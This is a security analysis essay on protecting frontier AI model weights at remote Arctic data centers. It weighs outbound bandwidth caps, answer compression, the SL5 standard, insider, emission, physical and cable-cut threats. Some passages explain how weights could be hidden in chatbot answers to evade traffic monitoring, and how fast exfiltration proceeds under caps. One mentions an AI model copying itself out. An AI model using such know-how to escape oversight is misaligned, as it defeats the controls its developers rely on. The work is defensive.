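If a theft of the weights has a 1 percent chance of being stopped each day, one that takes 200 days succeeds about 13 percent of the time. Compressing the weights sixteenfold shortens the theft to 12.5 days and raises its chance of success to about 88 percent.

In one scenario, a thief has taken over the server but cannot carry anything out of the building, and the defender checks that all outgoing traffic looks normal. The thief opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them. Hiding data in ordinary-looking text is slow, but a large service produces a lot of text. In comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reader imagined hiding 128 bytes in each user session. A billion sessions a month would then carry out 128 gigabytes, enough for a whole 125-gigabyte compressed copy of the weights.

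Brown and colleagues also tried three defenses: making the weights harder to compress, changing them regularly so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together, and adding a hidden watermark. They preferred the watermark because it took few resources and held up fairly well. But a watermark only helps the owner prove afterwards where a stolen model came from.

### Shrinking the answers helps the defender

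The owner can also compress the answers and then lower the cap. Greenblatt proposed splitting the service between an inner data center, which holds the strong model, and an outer one, which talks to users. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose loss would not matter. The weaker model predicts each next token, and the inner data center sends only enough information to correct the predictions. When the weaker model is nearly certain of a token and right, sending that token takes almost no data.

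This arrangement would suit a remote site well. The inner data center could be at Narvik and the outer one in Frankfurt, close to the users, with very little data passing between them. In an early test for Redwood Research, Fabien Roger compressed answers to less than 1 bit per token. Reaching the hoped-for 0.1 bits seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

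Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how well several kinds of answer compression work:

- **Exact compression.** Prediction by a small open model shrank real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their size. Adapting the small model to the topic of the conversation brought that down to about 9 percent. The user gets exactly the same text.
- **Rewriting.** The strong model first restates its answer as briefly as it can, and the site then compresses the result. Math and coding answers shrank to about 3 percent, but the user gets a different text.
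- **Yes-or-no questions.** A small model attempts the problem and asks the strong model ten questions about its attempt. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the site.

The questions never cross the boundary, because the inner site can run its own copy of the small model and work out what it would ask. With Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the strong one, ten bits corrected Haiku's answers on 23 to 72 percent of the easier test problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger Claude model had got right. On harder tests, the figure was 7 to 38 percent.

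That result is weaker than it looks, partly because the 72 percent comes from only 12 problems. Rinberg and colleagues also had Haiku answer its own questions. On grade-school math, it then fixed 19 percent of its errors, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered. On competition math, it fixed 11 percent alone and 7 percent with Opus. Much of the improvement thus came from having Haiku reason for longer. Rinberg writes that the method is not ready for production use.

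The table shows the effect of each level of compression on the site that sends out one million tokens a second, assuming four bytes of plain text per token. The figures are illustrative because the compression rates come from different kinds of text.

| How the answers leave | Cap needed | Time to remove 2 TB | After sixteenfold compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 32 Mbit/s | 5.8 days | 9 hours |
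| Numbered tokens, 16 bits each | 16 Mbit/s | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| Exact compression to 9 percent | 2.9 Mbit/s | 64 days | 4 days |
| Rewriting, 3 percent | 1 Mbit/s | 6 months | 12 days |
| Greenblatt's 0.1 bits per token | 0.1 Mbit/s | 5 years | 4 months |

With current methods, a site this busy can delay a competent thief by days or weeks. The delay is useful if a security team is watching, because the thief has to occupy a large share of the line the whole time. Even a delay of days would require the site to bundle many users' answers into each message, because the header of an ordinary internet packet is about 320 bits long, far larger than an answer compressed to a few bits.

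### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues place the Weight Enclaves inside a larger air-gapped network and use a hardware cap to limit what can pass from an enclave to the rest of that network. An outsider has no connection to the network, and someone who gets into it anyway is still slowed by the cap.

An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and engineers may not write or try out code there interactively. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place outside the enclave, in confined machines on the wider network.

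Thiergart and colleagues want companies to match the cap to the size of the model and the threat, and don't set a number themselves. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that needs to leave, and that otherwise a company needs other controls. To keep the output small, they suggest that an enclave throw away a model's intermediate reasoning and pass on only the answer. It could also send out a short plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside write the code.

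The rule that an enclave must fit in one facility does not specify whether a facility is a single building or a whole campus. If it is a single building, a training run spread over Narvik's three planned buildings would have to exchange its updates on disks carried between them.

The public cannot reach any system on the air-gapped network, so this design is not meant for a chatbot. It is meant mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a model's value to come from internal work than from customers.

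For copies that serve users, RAND proposed in 2024 a sealed, tamper-resistant module that would hold the weights and answer requests but have no way to output the weights themselves. RAND knew of no existing product like it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which security projects mattered most, and a tamper-proof weight module ranked eighth.

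A data center that only runs finished models is easier to secure than one that also trains them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for such a site. The design splits the system into separate parts, places one-way data diodes between them, and uses mathematical proofs to show that the most critical components behave as intended. RAND now thinks companies could build one with proven technology, though in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible for the time being. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

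### Disks by plane, truck or ship

The cap on outgoing data causes the most trouble when several sites train one model together. After each step, the sites have to combine their gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight. A full set of gradients has one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model. If the cap is low enough that stealing the weights would take a year, one exchange of gradients would also take about a year.

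*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes giving groups of chips just enough outside bandwidth to answer users in text, but not enough to take part in a large training run, so that inspectors could check that a country was keeping to a treaty.

Newer training methods need fewer exchanges. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, describes one called DiLoCo in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Each site trains on its own for, say, 100 steps before the sites combine their results. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites synchronize about every 17 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, which they call speculative, in which couriers carry the gradients between sites once a day.

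Disks could easily carry that much data. Fifty 20-terabyte drives fit in a few suitcases, and moving them once a day is equivalent to a line of about 93 gigabits per second. But with ten-second steps, a daily exchange means 8,640 steps between synchronizations, 86 times as many as in the DiLoCo example, and the versions at the different sites may drift too far apart to combine. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its graded attempts, probably suits this schedule better, because each site can spend most of the day generating attempts by itself.

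A remote site makes the schedule harder to keep. Narvik has roads and a railway to Sweden, so a truck could still get through when planes could not fly. Kangerlussuaq has a long runway, but no road connects it to another town. If a storm grounded flights there for three days, the other sites would have to wait or continue training without it. Ships are far too slow, since a supply ship every two weeks would allow only 26 exchanges a year, even if the fjord were open all year.

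Disks are much more practical for occasional deliveries. An isolated site that only runs finished models might need new weights every few months, and a courier could bring them on one flight. RAND requires strong encryption, and a lost disk would be nearly useless if the keys were sent separately. But the courier may have to cross a border, and RAND notes that states often gain access to travelers' devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection.

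The two sets of rules also conflict. RAND wants any storage device that leaves the isolated network to hold less than a hundredth of the weights, which would be 20 gigabytes in the example, and suggests optical discs. The only exception is for weights inside the sealed module, which does not exist yet. Under RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month, a single daily shipment of 2-terabyte gradients would use up more than three years' allowance. Thiergart and colleagues permit far larger shipments as long as the company encrypts and guards them. A company that followed their draft could tightly cap its network traffic and still send out a full copy of the weights by courier.

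### Work that fits behind a cap

An isolated site is best suited to work that needs a lot of computing and produces a small result. Training a model at a single site is the clearest case, because the only large file it produces is the weights, and those are supposed to stay. A model could also spend a day on a proof or a computer program and return a few hundred kilobytes. Studying a model's internals produces huge amounts of data, but researchers can analyze it in the enclave and send out only the findings.

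Text for a company's own staff also fits within the limit. At 0.5 megabits per second, 5.4 gigabytes can leave each day, or about 1.35 billion tokens of plain text. Shared among a thousand researchers, that is over a million tokens each, far more than anyone can read in a day.

AI agents use much more bandwidth than people do. Rinberg added up the usage of about 20 colleagues in AI safety research, who worked with coding agents and other tools, and found that the models sent them about 5 gigabytes a week in total. At that rate, a thousand users would need about 3.3 megabits per second, over six times the half-megabit cap. Lossless compression to a tenth of the size would bring that under the cap, but leave little room for busy hours.

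Greenblatt also proposed putting heavy users' computers next to the data center, in an intermediate zone with its own upload limit. Most research data would then never have to leave the local network. At a remote site, this would mean persuading researchers to move there or having them work by remote desktop. Remote desktops send screen images out of the site, and an ordinary session can use several megabits per second, though plain text commands need far less.

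A public chatbot can run behind a cap on outgoing data, though the cap would have to be fairly loose. Caps are a poor fit for services that produce speech, images or video, and for training runs spread over several sites. They are also a poor fit for customers who want to adapt a model and download the result, unless the result is only a small add-on to a public model.

### How weights and secrets can still get out

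A limit on outbound data protects only the copy of the weights behind it. Thiergart noted in the 2025 talk that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, although companies would probably stop allowing this. A company that serves its model from Virginia and Frankfurt also keeps copies there. Isolating one copy in the Arctic doesn't protect the others, and a thief would steal whichever copy is easiest to reach.

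People can also carry weights out, and a pocket drive can hold as much data as the cap lets through in a year. Brown and colleagues left this out of their model by assuming that the thief had no insider help. RAND points out that recruiting an insider may be easier than most people imagine, because recruiters can lie about who they are. For example, a recruiter could pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. At SL5, RAND therefore wants nobody to work with the system alone, and Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorized people in the secured zone at all times. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

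Storage devices brought into the site are a danger too. According to press reports that RAND cites, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program crossed an air gap when a mechanic plugged a USB device into either the control system or an engineer's computer. In 2008, malware from a USB stick found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East infected US Department of Defense computers. An isolated site needs regular software updates and replacement parts, so its owner cannot ban deliveries.

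A cap on outgoing data does little to protect small secrets. At 0.5 megabits per second, a megabyte of source code takes 16 seconds to send, and a 32-byte encryption key takes about half a millisecond. If a thief has already stolen an encrypted disk from a courier, that key may be all they still need. The cap also does little to protect research ideas, which RAND finds are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's knowledge.

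An intruder who controls the servers could run the model there, without the company's monitoring, and send out only the answers. Greenblatt considered this much less harmful than losing the weights, because the owner can end it by shutting the intruder out. The intruder could also use the site's chips to train a smaller imitation of the model that would be easier to smuggle out, but this would occupy many chips for a long time, and somebody would probably notice.

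A cap would also slow down an AI model that tried to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a kind of insider threat.

Supply chains are a weakness of every data center, isolated or not. The attackers who stole data on 110 million customers of the American retailer Target got in through the heating and cooling system. Attackers can also plant flaws in training data, for instance text written to make a model misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it, but they admit that today's screening is not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers. A cap on outgoing data doesn't address this at all, because it doesn't control what enters.

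A cap on outgoing traffic limits the damage from a planted flaw that makes a server or chip secretly send data out, unless the flaw is in the equipment that enforces the cap. For this reason, Greenblatt wants to split the outgoing fiber and have several separate devices count the traffic, some of them made in a completely different way from ordinary network equipment.

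## Distance as protection against intruders and attack

A cap on outgoing data cannot stop somebody who gets into the building and carries out a drive or wrecks the equipment. People who favor remote sites expect distance to help against such intruders, because strangers stand out and the company can control the surrounding land. They also expect it to leave a spy who wants to pick up stray signals from the equipment with nowhere to hide.

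### Strangers, land and neighbors

Strangers stand out more in some remote places than in others. Kangerlussuaq has only about 500 residents, and most would soon hear about a newcomer asking about the data center. Narvik is a port that exports Swedish iron ore, so foreign crews come and go all year, as do skiers. Building a data center would bring many outside workers to either place, and a device is easiest to hide in a wall during construction.

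A remote data center may be surrounded by empty land that its operator does not control. In 2024, the US government closed a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, fearing that its owners, who had bought the land two years earlier, could spy on the base (Shah and Feldman, 2026, *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*). If that could happen beside a missile base, a cloud company could easily miss an unfriendly buyer near its data center.

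The law may also limit how much land a company can close off. In Norway anyone may walk across uncultivated land, and in Greenland nobody can own land privately, so anyone who wants to use land there needs the authorities' permission. A company could fence its site, but it would need the government's help to keep people several kilometers away.

The best argument for a remote site is the comparison with shared data centers, where many companies rent racks in one building. According to Shah and Feldman, these make up more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American company could be training a model inches from the servers of a Chinese company that must obey Beijing's intelligence laws. Short-term local contractors constantly swap servers, and anyone with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a part. Landlords rarely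 disclose who else is renting.

Shah and Feldman don't cite a case of a tenant spying on a neighboring rack, though such a case might never become public. A company gets protection from such spying by having a building to itself, which it can also do in a suburb of Frankfurt. A remote site can have several tenants too. Nscale rents out computing power at Narvik, where Microsoft is a customer rather than the owner.

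### Stray emissions

Electronic equipment leaks faint radio waves, sound and vibration, and its power consumption varies with the work it does. Spies can sometimes reconstruct information from these signals. Governments call both the problem and the defenses against it TEMPEST.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is a study by the consulting firm Gladstone AI of how the US government might run a project to build superintelligence. It describes a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone. Other experts have argued that such leaks carry too little data to reveal a model's weights but might reveal a key that unlocks them. Harris and Harris think some states could plausibly extract weights directly under certain conditions, but they redacted the supporting passage.

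Shielding can weaken a radio signal far more than distance does. In open space a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener 5 kilometers away receives one ten-thousandth of the power that a listener at 50 meters would, a loss of 40 decibels. Thiergart and colleagues want the servers in a Weight Enclave kept inside metal enclosures built to an NSA specification, which requires a reduction of around 100 decibels, or ten-billionfold, at most frequencies. Distance alone would give the same reduction only if a listener who could otherwise stand 10 meters away were kept 1,000 kilometers away.

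Distance is still useful as a second layer of protection, for example when somebody leaves a shielded door open. It does little to stop signals that travel out along the power cables, so the draft also requires equipment that smooths the power supply. A spy also no longer needs a van parked outside, because a small battery-powered receiver could sit under the snow for weeks.

### Guards within five minutes

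Thiergart and colleagues take their five-minute alarm response from ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The rules allow 15 minutes if the material is locked in approved containers and nobody is in the room. Servers that run a model keep its weights in memory day and night, so the five-minute limit probably applies to them.

A remote site can't count on the police to meet either limit, so it has to keep its own guards. A site in a city would be wise to do the same, because police there often take longer than five minutes too. Guards in Frankfurt need to keep attackers out until armed police arrive, but in Kangerlussuaq reinforcements might have to fly more than 300 kilometers from Nuuk, if the weather allows. Private guards in Norway are ordinarily unarmed, so they may be able to delay professional attackers but not defeat them.

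Security engineers compare two times. A site is protected if

delay > response

where the delay is how long the walls and doors hold up an intruder after the first alarm, and the response is how long it takes a force that can stop the intruder to arrive. If the barriers hold for 10 minutes, guards who come in 5 minutes are fast enough and police who come in 40 are not. A remote site can make up for slow reinforcements with thicker doors.

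A thief also needs time inside. Copying 2 terabytes to a fast portable drive at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, so even a 15-minute response could interrupt the copying. A saboteur may need only seconds. Thiergart and colleagues let the company choose its rules based on whether it is worried only about theft or also about sabotage.

The guards would be affordable. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time people after allowing for holidays and sickness. Having four responders and one alarm monitor on duty at all times would take about 25 people. At $100,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million a year, about as much as the Narvik site would lose by standing idle for a day and a third.

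### A small staff at the end of one road

Recruiting staff is harder than paying them. Under the draft standard, only staff with the highest clearance may enter the secured zone unescorted. With the same allowance for holidays, keeping the required two people there around the clock takes about ten cleared employees. Vetting for this clearance includes interviews with candidates and their references. A company with several offices in one city could fairly easily replace two people who resigned in the same month, but a settlement of 500 has no reserve of staff to draw on.

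Outside specialists add to the work because an employee with the highest clearance must accompany every vendor at all times, and the company must log what the vendor does. If a cooling pump fails in Kangerlussuaq, the specialist may have to fly in from Denmark, and an escort has to stop other work until the repair is finished.

The company could fly in rotating crews, as oil platforms do. That would make recruitment easier, but the crews would spend about half the year at home, where a foreign intelligence service could approach them. Insiders are a major risk at any data center. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders were five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. It also notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to American AI data centers.

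Everything the site needs arrives by the same few routes, which makes deliveries easier to inspect but also lets a spy predict where to intercept them. Replacing heavy equipment is a bigger problem. Large transformers can weigh over 200 tons, too much for ordinary cargo planes, so they have to come by ship or rail. Narvik has an ice-free port and a railway. At Kangerlussuaq, the replacement for a transformer lost in December might have to wait for the ice in the fjord to melt, even if a spare were ready in Denmark. Harris and Harris found that many critical data center components were on back-order for several years, so a remote site should keep its own spares, well away from the equipment they would replace.

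Transformers and power lines usually stand outdoors and are hard to defend at any site. In April 2013, gunmen attacked the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. They cut nearby telecom cables, fired at the substation for about 20 minutes, damaged 17 transformers, and left about a minute before the police arrived. The repairs took nearly a month. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, which a remote campus fed by a single line could not do.

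Distance probably helps most against local anger. According to the American Security Project, protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, and Americans are more likely than foreign states to attack American data centers. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center. Few such people would travel to Greenland, but an intelligence service with a budget of $1 billion can easily send agents there. Distance therefore mostly keeps away attackers whom a fence and guards would have stopped.

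### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and that water from fire suppression did further damage. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that the strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, and Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments.

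AWS first wrote that "objects" had struck its infrastructure, and did not confirm the drone strikes until nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption, as The Stack noted. By March 3 it was warning customers that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

On September 15, 198 days after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE availability zones (groups of data centers that are meant to fail independently). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline too. AWS is replacing the equipment but has not said when service will return. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach.

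Cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the drone attacks of March 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to survive (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)). Chan reports that AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other. That spacing protects customers from a fire or a local power failure, but one country's drones can easily reach all the zones.

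The Gulf sites were not remote and stood in small, rich, well-connected countries with strong air defenses, so the strikes do not show whether an Arctic site would fare better. They do show that ordinary physical security, such as guards, fences and cameras, does not protect against this kind of attack, because it is designed to stop people on the ground.

They also suggest that protection depends on distance from the attacker rather than from the nearest town. The Gulf sites were at most a few hundred kilometers from Iran, whose long-range drones can fly around 2,000 kilometers. Narvik is about 640 kilometers from Murmansk, which is near the main bases of Russia's Northern Fleet. Kangerlussuaq is about 3,200 kilometers from Murmansk, which would put it out of range of such drones unless somebody launched them from a ship. Long-range missiles could reach either place.

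A remote location would not hide the site. Epoch AI can already follow construction at Narvik from satellite images, and a campus that gives off a hundred megawatts of heat is easy to spot in the snow. The Evenes air base near Narvik may provide some protection, but in a war it would be a target.

A drone strike may destroy one copy of the weights, but it doesn't give the attacker a copy, and a developer with another copy elsewhere can reload the model once it has the chips to run it. Theft could become easier afterward, when walls are open and firefighters and repair crews need to get in. The drives in the building should therefore be encrypted at all times.

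### Gladstone AI's claim of a cheap attack

Gladstone AI warned about physical attacks eleven months before the Gulf strikes. Harris and Harris visited one AI data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. One operator judged that a strike on a key component could cost under $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. The data center's security lead estimated that restoring the site would take at least six months, and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months.

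Readers cannot check the claim because the published version leaves out the method, the component and most of the reasoning. The cost comes from one unnamed operator, and the recovery time from one security lead at one site. Nobody tested the attack. The budget also seems to cover only materials, not planning, scouting or people willing to carry out the attack.

Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, adds that Harris and Harris learned of a real attack aimed at a component in a similar data center. The attack failed, but it could have taken the site offline for months if it had succeeded. This account also comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI said claims about its security appeared outdated, but it was responding to allegations about model theft, not this attack.

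The long recovery is the most believable part of the claim. AWS still had no date for full restoration after 198 days, although it had suffered a much heavier attack. At Narvik, six months of idle time would waste about $350 million by the earlier calculation.

Harris and Harris also report that cheap add-ons could block the least expensive versions of the attack. The claim is therefore less reliable as a forecast, but more useful as advice to companies. If both the fix and a spare component cost a few million dollars, a company has little reason to go without them. A remote site needs the spare more, because a replacement would take longer to arrive.

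### A foreign site and a remote site

For an American company, Narvik is both remote and abroad, which cause different problems. A data center in the Alaskan interior would be remote but under American law, while one in Frankfurt would be under German law but have police nearby and dozens of fiber routes.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies several risks of building abroad. A host government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and even close allies have their own laws and intelligence interests. The host also has leverage in a dispute because the company cannot move the data center. In unstable regions the buildings are physically vulnerable, and no agreement with the host can guarantee their safety. None of these risks depends on how far the site is from a town. The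 paper mainly sets out questions for later research and doesn't estimate how likely each risk is.

At Narvik, Norwegian law covers the building and the people who work there, but the operator is British and the main customer is American. Greenland governs itself in most matters, but Denmark is responsible for its police, defense and foreign policy, and the US president has repeatedly talked of acquiring the island. A large American data center there could become part of the dispute over the island.

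Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and resist tampering. Such chips would help against both a burglar and a host government that seized the site. Vendors do not claim that current commercial products withstand physical attack, so somebody who controls the building may eventually get the weights, even if the contract forbids it.

According to Shah and Feldman, a January 2025 rule restricting where companies could store model weights is effectively dead. The American Security Project points out that no legal framework defines what the US government must do to protect private, American-linked data centers abroad.

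### The price of hardening

Basic physical security is cheap compared with the rest of a data center. Construction cost about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, excluding chips, according to PitchBook (2026). At that rate, the 92 megawatts that Epoch AI projected for Narvik would cost roughly $980 million. Advanced security, such as better barriers and drone detection, can add as much as 5 percent, or about $49 million here. However, private operators in the United States have no right to shoot down the drones they detect.

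A nuclear-hardened bunker in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground, according to a bunker company owner quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. If hardening doubled the entire construction cost at Narvik, it would add about $1 billion to a site costing $3.5 billion, or 28 percent. The actual increase should be smaller, because much of that construction cost is for electrical and cooling equipment that costs about the same underground.

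Norway could put data centers underground more cheaply because it already has usable caverns. The Lefdal data center occupies a former mine on the west coast, and another near Stavanger uses an old NATO ammunition store inside a mountain. Rock also blocks radio emissions and slows intruders. The UAE has been considering underground data centers since the strikes, according to Tom's Hardware.

Brookings warns that jamming, air defenses, reinforced walls and underground halls may not reliably protect a site against sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones, or against damage to its external power supply. A company that moves its servers into a mountain still has to protect the power line, or keep enough generators and fuel inside to run until the line is repaired.

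## What an adversary gains by cutting, tapping or waiting

Even a data center inside a mountain needs a cable that runs outside, and cutting that cable is easier than attacking the data center. How much a cut achieves depends on what the site was doing at the time.

A site that answers users' requests loses its users as soon as its cables are cut. If the site cost as much as Narvik and the repair takes 40 days, leaving the equipment idle wastes about $76 million. Users may notice little if the developer runs the same model elsewhere and has spare chips there to handle their requests.

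If several sites train one model together and each holds a full copy, the others can continue with fewer chips when a cable cut isolates one of them. If each site holds a different part of the model, the whole run stops until the link is restored.

Training inside one building can continue after a cable cut if the data and the right staff are there. Large runs need a lot of attention. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or roughly every three hours. Software restarted the run after most interruptions, but people still had to replace broken parts. If the engineers who judge whether the training is going well work in San Francisco, the owner may pause the run rather than let it continue for weeks without them.

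### Locking down or running unwatched

A remote site may also depend on the cable for its security. Many companies watch their servers from a central office, which collects the logs and raises the alarm. The keys that decrypt the weights may also come from a key server outside the site, which checks each server's identity and software when it starts and then sends the key.

After a cut, servers already running still have the key in memory, but a server that restarts loses it and cannot get it back. If 1 percent of the working servers restart each day, a third of the servers will be out of use after 40 days.

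Some systems would lock completely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss chips that stop working unless they receive a periodic sign-off from a remote authority, which would make stolen or smuggled chips useless. At a cable-dependent site, the same feature would let anyone with an anchor switch the chips off. If a sign-off lasts L days and a repair takes R days, the site stands idle for

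R − L days

whenever R is larger than L. With a 7-day sign-off and a 40-day repair, that is 33 days, or about $63 million at Narvik's prices. A 60-day sign-off would avoid the loss, but somebody who seized the building could use the chips for up to 60 days.

A satellite link solves most of this problem because the messages are small. At one kilobyte per chip, sign-offs for 100,000 chips take 20 seconds to send at 40 megabits per second. The same link can also carry keys and alarms.

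A site that keeps running without its monitors has the opposite weakness. An intruder already on the servers can work for days without anyone outside seeing the alarms. The owner can reduce this risk by keeping logs on site in storage that nobody can overwrite, and by letting local guards and engineers shut the system down.

A company worried mainly about theft should therefore let the site lock if its cable is cut, and one worried mainly about sabotage should let it keep running. An air-gapped site with its own key server and security team doesn't face this choice, and its staff would notice a cut mainly because messages from other sites stopped.

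### Why a thief wants the cable to work

An adversary who has broken into the servers to steal the weights needs the cable to carry them out, but one who wants to stop the site doesn't need it. A state therefore rarely wants to steal from a site and cut it off at the same time.

Suppose a state is stealing weights through a tight cap on outgoing data and needs 64 days to copy them. If its navy cuts the cable on day 30 and the repair takes 40 days, the theft finishes on day 104 at the earliest. By then the owner may have changed the weights or found the intruder. Military planners call this problem intelligence gain and loss, and they consider what intelligence they would lose before they destroy an enemy's radio station.

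Theft is also usually worth more than a cable cut. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. A stolen copy of the best American model could close most of that gap at once, if China had enough chips to use it well. A 40-day cut that stopped all work on the next model would close less than a quarter of the gap, and a cut that only stopped a site from serving customers would not narrow it.

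Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state able to keep stealing weights may never fall far enough behind to need an attack. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article says that stealing weights is arguably already a form of sabotage, because it shrinks the owner's lead.

The argument assumes that the thief works over the network, but an employee could carry the weights out on a drive without using the cable. It assumes that a state's agencies coordinate, but the navy may not know what the intelligence service is doing. The argument is also weaker for a state with few AI chips, which may gain little from a copy of the weights and prefer to slow everyone else down.

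An adversary who cuts the cable after stealing a model's weights still has that model, and can use it while the owner's customers wait for service to return. The cut may also delay discovery of the theft if the data center sends its logs over the same cable.

### What a cut can do for a spy

A cut can push traffic onto a route that the attacker can read. On August 5, 1914, the day after Britain entered the First World War, a British ship cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables in the English Channel. Germany had to send its messages by radio and over cables owned by others. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic line that passed through London to propose an alliance with Mexico. British codebreakers read the message, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

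A cable cut could likewise force a data center's traffic onto a link that is easier to intercept. A document on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website lists pushing traffic onto other routes among the effects of a cable cut, along with drawing out repair ships. A remote site has few alternative routes, so an attacker can easily guess which one it will use, and a satellite backup is the easiest to intercept. If the owner encrypts the backup as carefully as the cable, the attacker gains very little from the rerouting.

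A cut could also help somebody install a tap. While a cable is dead, nobody can measure how much light gets through, so a second team could open it at another point without setting off an alarm. The repair adds new joints, which lose a little light and could mask the loss from the tap. No such case is publicly known. The owner can guard against it by measuring the whole cable after a repair and investigating any loss that the new joints don't explain.

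An outage is most likely to help a spy by leading staff to weaken security. After two weeks offline, with customers complaining, a manager may raise the limit on outgoing data, bypass an encryptor that will not restart, or let a visiting technician plug in a laptop. RAND's rule against connecting outside devices, even during a critical fault, is meant for this situation. Staff will probably follow it only if the company has decided beforehand what they may do in an outage and has practiced it.

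A cut also has a drawback for the adversary, because it alerts the owner. Engineers then read the logs, replace keys and inspect the equipment at both ends, and the company may pay for a second cable.

A spy who stays quiet can take each new model as it comes out. Suppose the defender has a 5 percent chance of finding the intruder each month. The intruder can then expect about 20 months of access. If cutting a cable sets off an inspection with a 50 percent chance of finding the intruder, the attacker gives up about 10 months of expected access for a few weeks of disruption.

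### A cut, a cyberattack or a strike

A saboteur has other options than the cable. The entries in the table are rough and assume a site with one cable route.

| | Cutting the cable | Cyberattack | Drone or missile strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to the attacker | Low: a ship and an anchor, or a power tool on land | Months of skilled work, perhaps years | Tens of thousands of dollars per drone, far more per missile |
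| What stops | Outside traffic | Possibly training, power or cooling | Everything in the damaged part |
| Typical delay | Two to eight weeks, longer in ice | Hours to months | Six months or more |
| Deniability | High at sea | Fairly high | Very low |
| Risk of retaliation | Low in peacetime | Moderate | High |

*Risk Beneath the Waves*, published by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates the average minimum cost of a cable repair at $500,000 to $1 million. It attributes 70 percent of all cable damage to fishing and dragged anchors, which makes sabotage easy to disguise as an accident.

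A cyberattack can disrupt or corrupt a data center's work. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes attacks on cooling and power controls, which leave less evidence of who was responsible than a physical strike does. It also cites research that found the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant regardless of the size of the training set.

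The damage may still be temporary. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version. If they notice the tampering after three hours, they lose about three hours of work. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

A strike causes the longest delay, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf learned from Iran's March 2026 attack, but the victim usually knows where it came from. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets in the region. It then threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates but did not attack it, according to Help Net Security. Iran was already fighting, and a state at peace would have far more to lose by launching a strike.

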